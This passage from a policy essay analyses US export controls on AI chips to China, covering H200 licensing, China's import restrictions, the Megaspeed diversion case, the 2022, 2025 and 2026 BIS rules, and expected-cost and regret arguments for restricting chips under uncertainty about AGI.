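| Cloud providers and their customers do not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | Forbidden users obtaining the models |
| The exporter describes the buyer's physical security | Theft or diversion |
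| An independent American laboratory tests samples from each shipment | Chips that are faster than the exporter declared |

The cap allows more sales than it sounds. If American customers have bought 2 million H200s, China may buy 1 million, and AMD's comparable chip has a separate allowance. But only American purchases of the same product count, so China's H200 allowance grows more slowly as American customers move to Blackwell and Rubin and buy fewer H200s.

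The condition on trained models could have a large effect. Alibaba rents out computing power and also publishes the weights of its Qwen models for anyone to download. Read literally, the condition would bar Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on licensed H200s, unless BIS agreed.

BIS can verify a chip's speed in a laboratory and check sales totals against company accounts. The conditions on customers are much harder to enforce. The exporter certifies that no military user will have access, but it learns from the Chinese buyer who the users are. BIS reserved the right to check these statements by any method it thought appropriate, though inspectors would need China's cooperation to look inside a Chinese data centre.

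The testing condition also raises money for the government. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before sending them to China, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff when they arrive. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government chose a tariff on imports.

### What China did with the offer

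The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. China's government then restricted the imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. In November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were stuck in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

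An H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and about twice as fast as an Ascend 950. Epoch AI expected Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If all of them were Ascend 950s, the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong would have about four fifths of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. China's government was prepared to leave that much computing power in storage while its companies were short of it.

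The Chinese government had prepared ways to block foreign chips. Rhodium Group noted that energy efficiency rules from 2024 technically barred data centres from installing the H20, though nobody enforced them, and that the government could also use cybersecurity reviews against foreign chips. The Institute for Progress had considered another explanation for Beijing's earlier restrictions, which was that China might be refusing weaker chips to get better ones in trade talks. Either way, supporters of sales seem to have been right that Chinese developers wanted Nvidia's chips, but wrong to assume that Beijing would let developers become dependent on them.

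Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. BIS had issued its remote access rule the day before, but Beijing's limits alone would be reason enough to stop.

These sales paid for little American research. Nvidia reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, so licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent. Its revenue had doubled in a year, and hardly any of that growth came from China. An unrestricted Chinese market would bring in far more, but Nvidia clearly has enough money to develop its next chip.

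### Rhodium's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares a transactional policy of selling access with one of strict enforcement. Under the first, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud providers. Under the second, the government and Congress stop smuggling, enforce the limits on remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The paper measures the compute gap as the computing power installed in the United States divided by the total available to Chinese firms.

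| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

In 2027 Chinese firms would have about 70 per cent more computing power under the transactional policy than under the strict one, while the United States would have the same amount under both. The result for 2030 depends heavily on how much Chinese factories produce. If they produce the same amount under both policies, strict enforcement still leaves the larger gap between the two countries.

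Supporters of sales expect them to hold Chinese chipmakers back, and expect controls to spur them on. If they are entirely right, sales with slow growth in Chinese chipmaking should be compared with strict enforcement and fast growth. The gap in 2030 is 5 times in both cases, but strict enforcement would have given the United States a larger lead in 2027. The case for sales would then depend on what happens after 2030, when China would still need American chips only if its own factories were weak.

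Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled mix of the two policies, because Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers keep gaining and losing influence. It also considers the transactional policy incoherent unless the government first stops Chinese companies from getting smuggled chips or renting chips from unregulated data centres. Companies with those options have little reason to accept American conditions.

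### Megaspeed and the limits of customer checks

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, became the best-known example of such a back door in November 2026. On 23 November BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, with a presumption that it would deny them licences. In its filing, BIS cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS did not say in the rule that a diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. American and Singaporean investigations were still under way on 24 November, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

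Trump administration officials have argued that selling some AI chips to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips that its developers get "addicted" to the American technology stack, while withholding the best ones. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a similar case, arguing that export controls push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers such as Huawei.

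Jensen Huang was once certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*. He later told senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that he had not believed Megaspeed was involved. Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

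In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, draws on reporting by *The New York Times* to describe how Megaspeed got past the checks. In October 2023, BIS extended the chip controls to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. About three weeks later, a new Singapore company took over Megaspeed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang. Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider four days after that.

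Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a large commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on AI chips. The sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies that had bought Nvidia's chips kept supplying it. Rhodium Group cites press reports that the Commerce Department paused its own investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. None of this proves that Nvidia knew of any diversion. McGuire sees "at a minimum, a massive compliance failure" and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

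The licensed H200 sales differ from this case because Alibaba and Tencent are openly Chinese and BIS examines each application, so nobody has to discover who owns the buyer. Supporters could argue that the affair strengthens their case, because legal sales let the government see where chips go. The illegal trade is large. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate from their firm's own data that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, that would be roughly a million H100s. But smugglers can also offer Blackwell chips, so legal sales of the H200 would not end the smuggling.

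Licensed sales share Megaspeed's other weakness, because the seller can't track who uses a chip once a customer rents it out. When a senator asked Huang about cloud companies whose clients might include the Chinese military, he replied that "knowing your end users is a real problem" because they were not his customers. Nvidia had already deployed Fleet Intelligence, a technology meant to help verify where its chips are. It could expose a server that has moved from Malaysia to China, but it would help much less if an army laboratory used another name to rent an H200 that sits lawfully in an Alibaba data centre.

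## Which restrictions each reason would justify

The government's reason for restricting chips determines whether it matters that an army laboratory could rent an H200 under another name. Suppose that the laboratory wants one server for a missile simulation, a group of hackers wants two servers to run Kimi K3, and a large Chinese internet company wants to rent 50,000 chips in Malaysia to train a general-purpose model. An official worried about weapons would stop the laboratory and might let the internet company go ahead. An official worried about AGI would stop the internet company but might ignore the laboratory, because one server adds almost nothing to a country's total computing power. An official worried about misuse would see little point in tracking down two servers and would ask how the hackers got a model that attacks networks on request.

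These officials would write different rules:

| Reason | What to restrict | Whom to restrict | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use | Chips with high 64-bit speed; design and engineering software; any item for weapons work | Named laboratories, army units and their suppliers | China can run the same simulations as well without American technology |
| Misuse | Weights of the most capable closed models; access to running models without safeguards | Customers in any country who fail identity checks | Anyone can download an equally capable model, or defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits |
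| AGI | A country's total compute, including rented chips; chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory | Every company based in the rival country, and its foreign subsidiaries | China can make enough chips for the largest projects, or more compute no longer produces better AI |

The military argument gives little reason to withhold Nvidia's H20, which is poor at 64-bit arithmetic, but the AGI argument does give a reason, because the chip's fast memory makes it good at running large models. The misuse argument has little to do with chips. The government came closest to acting on it in June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users.

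### The supercomputer test of 1995

American officials had to decide which computers were worth controlling long before anyone sold AI chips. In 1991 the United States and Japan agreed to treat any computer above 195 Mtops (million theoretical operations per second) as a supercomputer, and the Commerce Department raised the limit to 1,500 in February 1994. Ordinary workstations kept exceeding the limit. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, an employee asked him to lift it because the company's workstations were now above it.

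The Commerce and Defense departments sponsored a study of the problem at Stanford University. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995), in *Building on the Basics*, concluded that officials can justify a control only if three conditions hold:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need the performance, and nobody can solve them well without it.
- Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to pursue those problems.
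- The computers have features that make them possible to control.

They turned the conditions into a range for the limit. The limit must be above the performance that a rival can build at home or buy freely, because controls below that level only burden sellers. To find this lower bound, they looked at how many units manufacturers made, how small the machines were and how many channels they were sold through. The limit must also be below the performance that the important uses require, or the controls won't cover the machines those uses need.

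In mid-1995 they put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. Weapons research needed at least about 7,000, and military operations such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles needed about 10,000. A limit between 5,000 and 7,000 therefore made sense, and the existing one was much too low. But they expected the lower bound to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. By their figures, ordinary computers would be good enough for the less demanding weapons research within about two years, and for many of the military operations within five.

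Goodman and colleagues therefore wanted officials to review the limit at least once a year. They also recommended a list of uses as the main justification for the controls. Officials would delete a use once someone showed that computers beyond the reach of export controls could handle it at a reasonable cost, and would add new uses as they arose. According to Georgia Tech's catalogue entry for *Building on the Basics*, the study provided much of the basis for the policy that Clinton announced in October 1995. A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, found that the controls were still viable but much weaker. It was becoming harder to find a use that was extremely important, that a country of concern would pursue, and that controls could severely delay.

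To fit AI chips, the test needs a limit that accounts for both how many chips a buyer has and how fast each one is, because AI developers link tens of thousands of chips. The test was designed for individual computers, and the study gave little attention to networks of computers, although it warned that a single performance figure suits networks badly.

### The test applied to AI chips

The military argument easily meets the first two conditions, since Chinese scientists do simulate nuclear and hypersonic weapons and need fast computers to do so. It has more trouble with the condition of control. LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer built without American chips, reached 1.54 exaflops, about fifteen times the 100 petaflops at which the 2022 rule defines a supercomputer. At a smaller scale, a laboratory may need only a few dozen smuggled H100s, and inspectors are unlikely to notice so few.

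Controls can still make a named laboratory pay more and wait longer. Goodman and colleagues saw value in forcing rivals to acquire technology at "greater cost, effort, delay, and uncertainty", but they recommended doing this through means other than hardware controls, such as giving American scientists new machines well before foreign scientists got them.

A limit on chips cannot prevent misuse. Sixteen H200s are enough to run Kimi K3, and smugglers can easily supply that many. To work, a limit would have to be below sixteen chips, and officials have no hope of enforcing one that low.

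Restrictions would work better on model weights, because a developer that keeps its weights secret controls them completely. A limit on weights would have to be set above the ability of the best open-weight model, which jumps whenever someone publishes a better one. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so officials would have to revise the limit several times a year to keep it between the two.

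The AGI argument supports the restriction that is easiest to enforce, because large numbers of chips are hard to hide. Epoch AI's estimates put Huawei's Horinger site at 81,000 H100s and imply about 1.2 million for Colossus 2. A limit on total compute could be set anywhere between those figures. Smuggling makes that margin less secure, since the smuggled chips that Nanos and colleagues estimated would also add up to roughly a million H100s. But nobody has reported a Chinese site where that many work together.

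The condition about uses is harder to meet for the AGI argument. Goodman and colleagues could visit weapons designers and ask how much computing their programs took. Nobody can do this for AGI, so officials cannot tell whether a given limit is stricter than necessary or already too loose to matter.

They could define the use as keeping up with the best American model. The compute required then rises with each new American data centre, and the control passes the test for as long as China stays behind, with no set end date. Or they could pick a fixed level of ability, such as that of today's best model. If the cost of reaching a given level falls by three quarters every year, as Amodei guessed in January 2025, then a sixteenth of the compute is enough after two years, so China would get closer to that level even without adding chips. A limit based on a fixed level of ability would have to fall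 quickly to keep working, whereas Goodman and colleagues expected their limit to rise.

### The 2022 rule

BIS based the October 2022 rule mainly on military use, yet it required a licence for every buyer in China. This requirement fits the AGI argument, under which a bank's chips matter as much as an army's. The military argument justifies requiring a licence for every buyer only if military-civil fusion makes each one a possible supplier to the army.

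The rule requires a licence for even a single chip above the limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security later explained that Chinese military and intelligence services could benefit from "even small quantities". That is a military reason, since a few chips can run a radar simulation but cannot change who builds AGI. The rule also covers the whole country, as the AGI argument would justify, so it is stricter than either argument alone requires.

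Total processing performance (TPP) is also a poor measure of a chip's usefulness for weapons simulations, because it doesn't indicate the chip's 64-bit speed. An official who cared only about these simulations would have set a separate limit on 64-bit speed, as BIS did in its definition of a supercomputer. The restrictions on chipmaking tools fit the AGI argument best, because they slow China's efforts to replace American chips in significant numbers, but they also fit the Phytium case.

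### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 BIS moved from small quantities to large ones. It argued in the AI Diffusion Rule that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so the government should influence where in the world companies build them. The Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, then relaxed the requirement for three groups to different degrees:

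- **Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan.** Companies with headquarters there could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain conditions.
- **China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.** The existing restrictions stayed in place.
- **Everywhere else.** Exporters could send small orders without a licence if they notified BIS. Larger orders counted against a national quota for 2025 to 2027, and data centres that BIS had validated could get more.

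Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes two forms of validation. A company from the United States or certain allied countries could get a single approval to build data centres in any country not under an arms embargo. Other companies needed approval for specified locations. Such approvals involve checks that suit the military and misuse arguments. In August 2026 the conditions, as republished by CustomsMobile, still required an applicant to meet security standards, have no ties to military or intelligence users and show respect for human rights.

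The quotas fit only the AGI argument. Poland, a NATO member, was not among the eighteen listed countries, and no official had accused it of building weapons against the United States. BIS justified the worldwide reach by pointing to Chinese companies that had bought chips through subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries. That is a reason to examine buyers in third countries, but quotas also limit buyers with no Chinese connection. The quotas make more sense if the government wanted, regardless of the rival, to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few trusted countries.

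The chip industry opposed the rule's breadth. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) called it "simply incorrect" that the rule would address only the starkest risks, and objected that BIS was controlling mainstream products, including consumer ones, "regardless of use case or cluster size". The group's members stood to lose sales, but its criticism of the rule's design had some merit. The exceptions would have spared many small orders a licence, but not the notices and certificates.

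The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also created the first control on model weights. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, it covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At 40 per cent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month to perform that many operations. BIS hoped to gain time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and to develop safeguards, before the weights spread. The control fits the misuse argument well, because thieves can immediately send a copy of the weights anywhere. It also fits the AGI argument, because a rival who stole the weights would have the model without needing the huge data centre that trained it.

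For misuse, though, the control was too narrow. BIS left out open-weight models, in line with its general practice, and put no new restrictions on using a model over a network, so the rule would not have stopped the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 or anyone who downloads Kimi K3. The fixed threshold would also have become less effective over time. At Amodei's rate of improvement, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model of January 2025 with a sixteenth of the computing two years later, well below the licensing threshold.

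### The November 2026 rule

BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network fell outside the export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips that it could not buy, which left a large gap in any effort to limit a country's total compute.

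Since 19 November 2026, an exporter has needed a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS decides case by case. Morrison Foerster explains how the limit of 12,000,000 in combined TPP works:

- It applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work over a network as a unified whole.
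- A company's nationality depends on its headquarters and on those of its ultimate parent.
- A data centre that starts supplying such customers later also needs a licence, even if someone else originally imported the chips.
- Data centres that were already supplying them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

This rule fits the AGI argument more closely than any earlier one, because BIS measures total computing power and counts rented chips. About 760 H200s reach the limit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP was 2.7 times the limit, so a company could no longer rent a cluster like that without a licence. The limit is low for a rule about the most advanced models, since 760 H200s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a company could evade a higher limit more easily by dividing its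 rentals among many sites.

Some of that evasion is still possible. A company that rented just under the limit at each of 100 unconnected data centres would have about 76,000 H200s, with nearly as much computing power as Horinger. It could use them to run millions of conversations with a finished model, since separate copies of the model do not need to communicate, but it would find it hard to train one model on them because the chips would have to exchange results constantly.

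The rule is much less useful against the harms that BIS listed. A weapons laboratory could rent 750 H200s without reaching the limit, which would give it about one and a half times the 64-bit speed of the original Tianhe-2, although other rules on military users might prevent this. Forty-seven copies of Kimi K3, each running on sixteen chips, would also fit below the limit. BIS named cyber-espionage and disinformation as reasons for the rule, but the same document formally abolished the control on model weights, the part of the Diffusion Rule that best suited the misuse argument.

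The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted commercial recommender systems because they "do not pose the same national security threat". This makes sense under the military argument, because recommending videos does not help to design missiles. It makes less sense if the concern is disinformation, because recommender systems decide which posts people see. The exemption also weakens the rule as a limit on total compute, because a Chinese company can move its recommendation work to rented chips in Malaysia and use the chips this frees at home to train AI models.

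A separate part of the rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. All three arguments support preventing diversion. Stan (2026) noted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. The exemption suits an official who wants American firms to own the world's computing power. An official worried about misuse would care who the customers are, regardless of the nationality of the company that owns the chips.

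BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging firms must make on designers from countries subject to licence requirements. This fits the military argument, because Phytium had its processors made abroad. It also fits the AGI argument, because a Chinese designer could otherwise get large numbers of AI chips from a foreign factory.

### The defence of breadth

Defenders of broad rules can answer that the government does not need a separate rule for every danger. A limit on advanced chips makes weapons laboratories pay more, delays the next Chinese model and reduces the number of copies that hackers can run. Officials who disagree about AGI can all support it. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) for closing loopholes, keeping chips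 out of "ill-intentioned hands" and protecting the American lead in AI.

Narrow rules have also failed repeatedly. NUDT got round its listing by using an alias, Nvidia got round the limit on link speed by selling the A800, and Chinese companies got round the limits on shipments first by using subsidiaries abroad and then by renting chips.

Complicated rules are hard even for honest companies to follow. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 because exporters were unsure whether the requirement for subsidiaries still applied after the Diffusion Rule ended, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

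This is a strong defence of covering all Chinese companies, because an exporter can check a buyer's headquarters more easily than its intentions. It is a weaker defence of the other excesses. A wider chip rule does nothing about open-weight models, and checking Polish buyers would achieve most of what a quota for Poland does. Broader restrictions also cause American firms to lose more customers, whom Huawei may gain.

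### No common test of success

A rule with several aims is hard to judge, because a defender can always cite whichever aim is going well. Results already differ by aim. Costello estimates that Chinese army units took about a year to find ways around the 2022 rule, so the military aim had temporary success. The best open-weight models have moved closer to the closed ones on hacking tests, so the misuse aim is now further from being met. American firms still have several times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which is a success for the AGI aim, although their models are only about half a year apart.

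The same problem affects any decision to loosen the controls. If China's army obtained some of the licensed H200s but the country's total stayed under the cap, an official worried about military use would call the policy a failure, while one worried about AGI could call it a success.

Goodman and colleagues answered this with their list of uses. BIS could state the reason for each provision and what evidence would lead it to change or drop that provision. The Export Control Reform Act already calls for continuous evaluation of how controls affect American technological leadership, so yearly reviews of the other aims would not be a big change. With such a list, officials would have had to reconsider the 100-petaflop supercomputer limit when LineShine exceeded it fifteenfold. They could still have kept the limits on rented computing power, which rest on a different reason and need different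 evidence.

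## Uncertainty as a reason to act

Officials can list military uses of chips, such as simulating a warhead, and give evidence for each, but nobody could have supplied that kind of evidence for AGI in 2022. According to Webster's account in WIRED, some officials saw this as a reason to restrict chips, because "the uncertainty itself was cause for alarm".

Ignorance alone doesn't favour either policy. An official who knows nothing about AGI has no more reason to stop chip sales than to encourage them. The argument needs another premise, and the officials could have had any of these in mind:

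- A small chance of a very large loss outweighs a modest cost that is certain.
- Restricting early keeps a choice open that waiting would destroy.
- Several different dangers call for the same policy, so officials need not agree on which of them is real.

In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan said he did not think AGI was inevitable by 2030, but he treated the possibility that it was near as a "planning assumption" because its effects would be so large.

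### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose that AGI is either near or not, and that the government must decide on chip sales before it knows. If AGI is not near, restricting sales costs C in lost business and other harm. If AGI is near, selling costs L, because China gets closer to building it. When the probability that AGI is near is p, restricting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C and selling has an expected cost of p × L. Restricting is therefore the better choice when

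p > C / (C + L)

With C at 1 and L at 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5 per cent, so an official could think AGI very unlikely and still support the controls.

That result assumes that controls prevent the whole loss. If they prevent only a fifth of it, the loss they avert falls from 20 to 4 and the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If restricting also costs 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

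The formula also flatters the controls, because it counts their cost only when AGI is not near. Nvidia loses the same sales in either case. If the government pays C whatever happens, restricting is worthwhile only when p is greater than C / L:

| Cost of restricting | Loss that controls avert | Threshold if the cost arises only when AGI is not near | Threshold if the cost always arises |
|---|---|---|---|
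| 1 | 20 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 25% |
| 5 | 4 | 56% | Never worthwhile |

These numbers are invented, but they show that two officials with the same AGI timeline can reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about how well controls work. There is little evidence on any of the three quantities.

No official has published the probability they had in mind in 2022. When Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked Tarun Chhabra how much a "single-digit, low double-digit probability" of radical change had influenced policy, Chhabra did not give a figure. By then he worked for Anthropic, which expected transformative AI within three years, and he thought that even if that forecast were discounted to a probability of "60% or 70%", it would have large implications for strategy. A probability of 8 per cent would justify controls only in the first row of the table, while 65 per cent would justify them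 in every row except where restricting would do more harm than it could ever prevent.

The Cold War offers some evidence of how well export controls work. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) studied CoCom, the committee through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan withheld advanced technology from the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that restrictions on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Soon afterwards, the CIA revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

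Even decades later, Lind and Mastanduno could not separate the effect of the controls from that of the Soviet economy, which was bad at absorbing the technology it did obtain. They suspect the economy mattered more. Chinese companies are much better at using the technology they get, so similar controls might be less effective against China. But Lind and Mastanduno consider the chip industry close to ideal for such controls, because so few firms supply it.

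Estimates of the cost are no firmer. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* cites an April 2024 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that export controls "impose significant costs on domestic firms" that make the restricted technologies. Asia Society goes well beyond that finding when it forecasts that the controls will "cripple" American makers of chipmaking tools. Nvidia has grown with hardly any help from sales to China, so retaliation by China could easily cost more than lost chip sales.

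### Expected cost and greatest regret

An official who distrusts every forecast of AGI can use a rule that needs no probabilities, which is to minimise the greatest possible regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result that any available choice would have produced in the same circumstances. The official works out the greatest regret that each choice could bring and picks the choice for which it is smallest.

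In the simple version of the example, restricting brings a regret of C if AGI is not near, and selling brings a regret equal to the avertable loss if it is. The regret rule therefore favours restricting whenever the avertable loss is greater than C, which means restricting in the first two rows of the table and selling in the third. Minimising expected cost leads to the same choices if the probability that AGI is near is 50 per cent, so an official who follows the regret rule is in effect assuming that probability.

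The two methods disagree when AGI is unlikely. Suppose that AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, that restricting exports costs 1 if it does not arrive, and that selling costs 4 if it does. The expected cost is 0.9 for restricting and 0.4 for selling, so expected cost favours selling. The greatest possible regret is 1 for restricting and 4 for selling, so the regret rule favours restricting.

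"The uncertainty itself was cause for alarm" sounds more like the regret rule, since it treats the lack of a forecast as a reason to restrict. But Sullivan does seem to care about likelihoods. After he left office, he read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, and called people to ask "how right is this?" Some technologists told him it was entirely credible, and others thought it less so.

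An official can still act on conflicting answers like these if the whole plausible range lies above the threshold. If the experts' estimates run from 10 to 60 per cent and the threshold is 5 per cent, every estimate supports controls. If the threshold is 20 or 56 per cent, it falls within the range and the official can't decide from the estimates alone. Studying whether the controls work would then be more informative than asking another expert about AGI.

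### Keeping the choice open

The case for acting early depends on a sale being harder to reverse than a delay. The United States cannot recall a chip after it is sold, but it can withhold a chip in January and still allow its sale in June, though at a lower price. The difference is greater for chipmaking machines because they stay useful for many years.

Suppose that the government will learn within a year whether AGI is near. Restricting sales for that year does 1 unit of harm if AGI is not near, and selling does 6 units of harm if it is. Restricting therefore has the lower expected harm if the probability that AGI is near exceeds 1/7, or about 14 per cent. An official who puts that probability at 20 per cent will restrict sales for now and resume them if AGI turns out not to be near.

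The value of waiting depends on whether the government can later undo the harm from restricting. If customers who turn to Huawei during the year never come back, and their loss adds 2 to that harm, the threshold rises to 3/9, or 33 per cent, and the same official should sell.

China's retaliation is one of several things that make that difficult. The Wire China describes a cycle in which Beijing cut American access to a growing range of critical minerals and rare earths. Chhabra recalled that China had already restricted gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, in response to some of the technology controls, and had aimed these restrictions at American allies. The much harsher limits on rare earths came in 2025, during a tariff war, so the chip controls were at most one cause of them. Because these limits came later, an official who judged the harm from the controls by China's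 response in the first year would have underestimated it.

Loosening the controls has not restored the old trade either, since lifting US restrictions can't make Beijing trust the supply again. Beijing has kept hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and Betz (2026) reported in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that Nvidia had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its next forecast.

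American politics is another obstacle. Lind and Mastanduno found that Cold War controls that officials meant to be narrow kept expanding, partly because politicians competed to look tough. They see the same incentive in policy towards China. Officials may therefore adopt a measure as a pause while they learn more, but it can last for decades, as CoCom did.

Chhabra gives the strongest reply. Like Amodei, he argues that the most serious permanent harm, a rival Chinese chip industry, would have come about without the controls. American action against the Chinese telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei during the first Trump administration had already convinced Beijing that it could not depend on American technology. In his view, China usually buys a product until it can make its own, then pushes out the foreign supplier. If he is right, the controls add little to the permanent harm, and the threshold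 in the example goes back towards 14 per cent.

Helen Toner, the interim executive director of CSET, partly agrees. She told the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025 that China had assumed since at least 2015 that the United States would cut it off. But she had not seen good answers on how much the chip controls helped Chinese manufacturers. She said opponents of the controls tend to assume they help those manufacturers a great deal, while supporters tend to assume they hardly help at all.

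Toner thinks the case for restricting chipmaking tools is much clearer. Very few companies make the most advanced ones, and China remains dependent on American chips if it cannot make its own. CSET's early research recommended such controls, so she is defending her own organisation's advice, but the reasoning fits the argument about keeping choices open. A government that withholds the tools can still decide later whether to sell chips, a choice it may lose if it sells the tools.

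### One policy for several fears

Officials who worry about different dangers can combine their reasons for the controls, because the controls cost the same however many dangers they reduce. Suppose the controls cost 1 unit and have an expected benefit of 0.4 units against each of three dangers (Chinese weapons, misuse of AI and AGI). No single danger would justify the controls, but their total expected benefit of 1.2 units exceeds their cost.

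The benefits add up this way only if chip controls reduce all three dangers, and they do little against misuse. If the benefit from preventing misuse is only 0.1, the total falls to 0.9 and the drawbacks of the controls outweigh their benefits. An official who counts reasons without estimating how much the controls reduce each danger will overestimate the case for them.

Agreement on the controls can also hide disagreement about their purpose. Toner saw "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal. She said people in Washington could support almost anything that would hurt China without having to explain how they would tell whether it was working. She added that the public case for the controls kept changing, and had by then become David Sacks's view that "winning" means a larger share of the chip market, a standard by which selling chips to China is a success.

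Chhabra's recollection suggests that officials also chose which of their reasons to emphasise. He said that the development of language models was a "big focus" in 2022, but that the chips' use in computers for nuclear modelling and weapons design was easiest for people to understand. He called that reason true, though "not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". He was speaking almost three years later, after language models had become famous, so hindsight may have influenced his memory. If he remembers correctly, the government's most prominent reason was not the one that mattered most to an architect of the policy.

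The disagreement becomes visible when somebody proposes a change. Some analysts want the United States to rent computing power to foreign customers instead of selling them chips, because it could then cut off anyone who misused it. Toner pointed out that whether renting is better depends on what the government wants to achieve. Renting suits a government that wants to earn money from Chinese companies while monitoring what they do. A government that wants to deny China computing power should neither rent nor sell, and one that mainly wants revenue should sell.

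Ending the controls is even harder, because their defenders can cite whichever reason still applies. Chhabra would answer that a contest lasting decades needs support that survives a change of president, and he is proud of the "really strong bipartisan consensus" he helped to build. He has a point, since a policy that required Congress and several departments to agree on AGI would probably never have begun. But a lasting consensus also makes the controls harder to reverse, which weakens the argument that they keep choices open.

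### Whether the reasoning proves too much

The threshold formula can justify almost any restriction if the assumed disaster is large enough. Raising L from 20 to 2,000 lowers the threshold from about 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, and no evidence about AGI could show that the probability is lower than that.

Something similar happened in the Cold War, when the Defense Department drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of critical technology based on the Bucy Report of 1976. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the report argued that even the widespread commercial use of computers should be controlled, because it improved the Soviet Union's "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

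Defenders of precaution can reply that a large feared loss is not enough to justify a restriction, which must also avert a good share of that loss without doing too much harm. Keeping computers from Soviet accountants would have failed this test, because it would have blocked a lot of trade and hardly slowed a weapons programme. Chhabra applies a similar rule to chips. He accepts some harm to civilian users and would "take more risk" if the technology could be transformative. This is reasonable up to a point, but how much harm is permissible then depends on how transformative officials expect AI to be, which is what they know least about.

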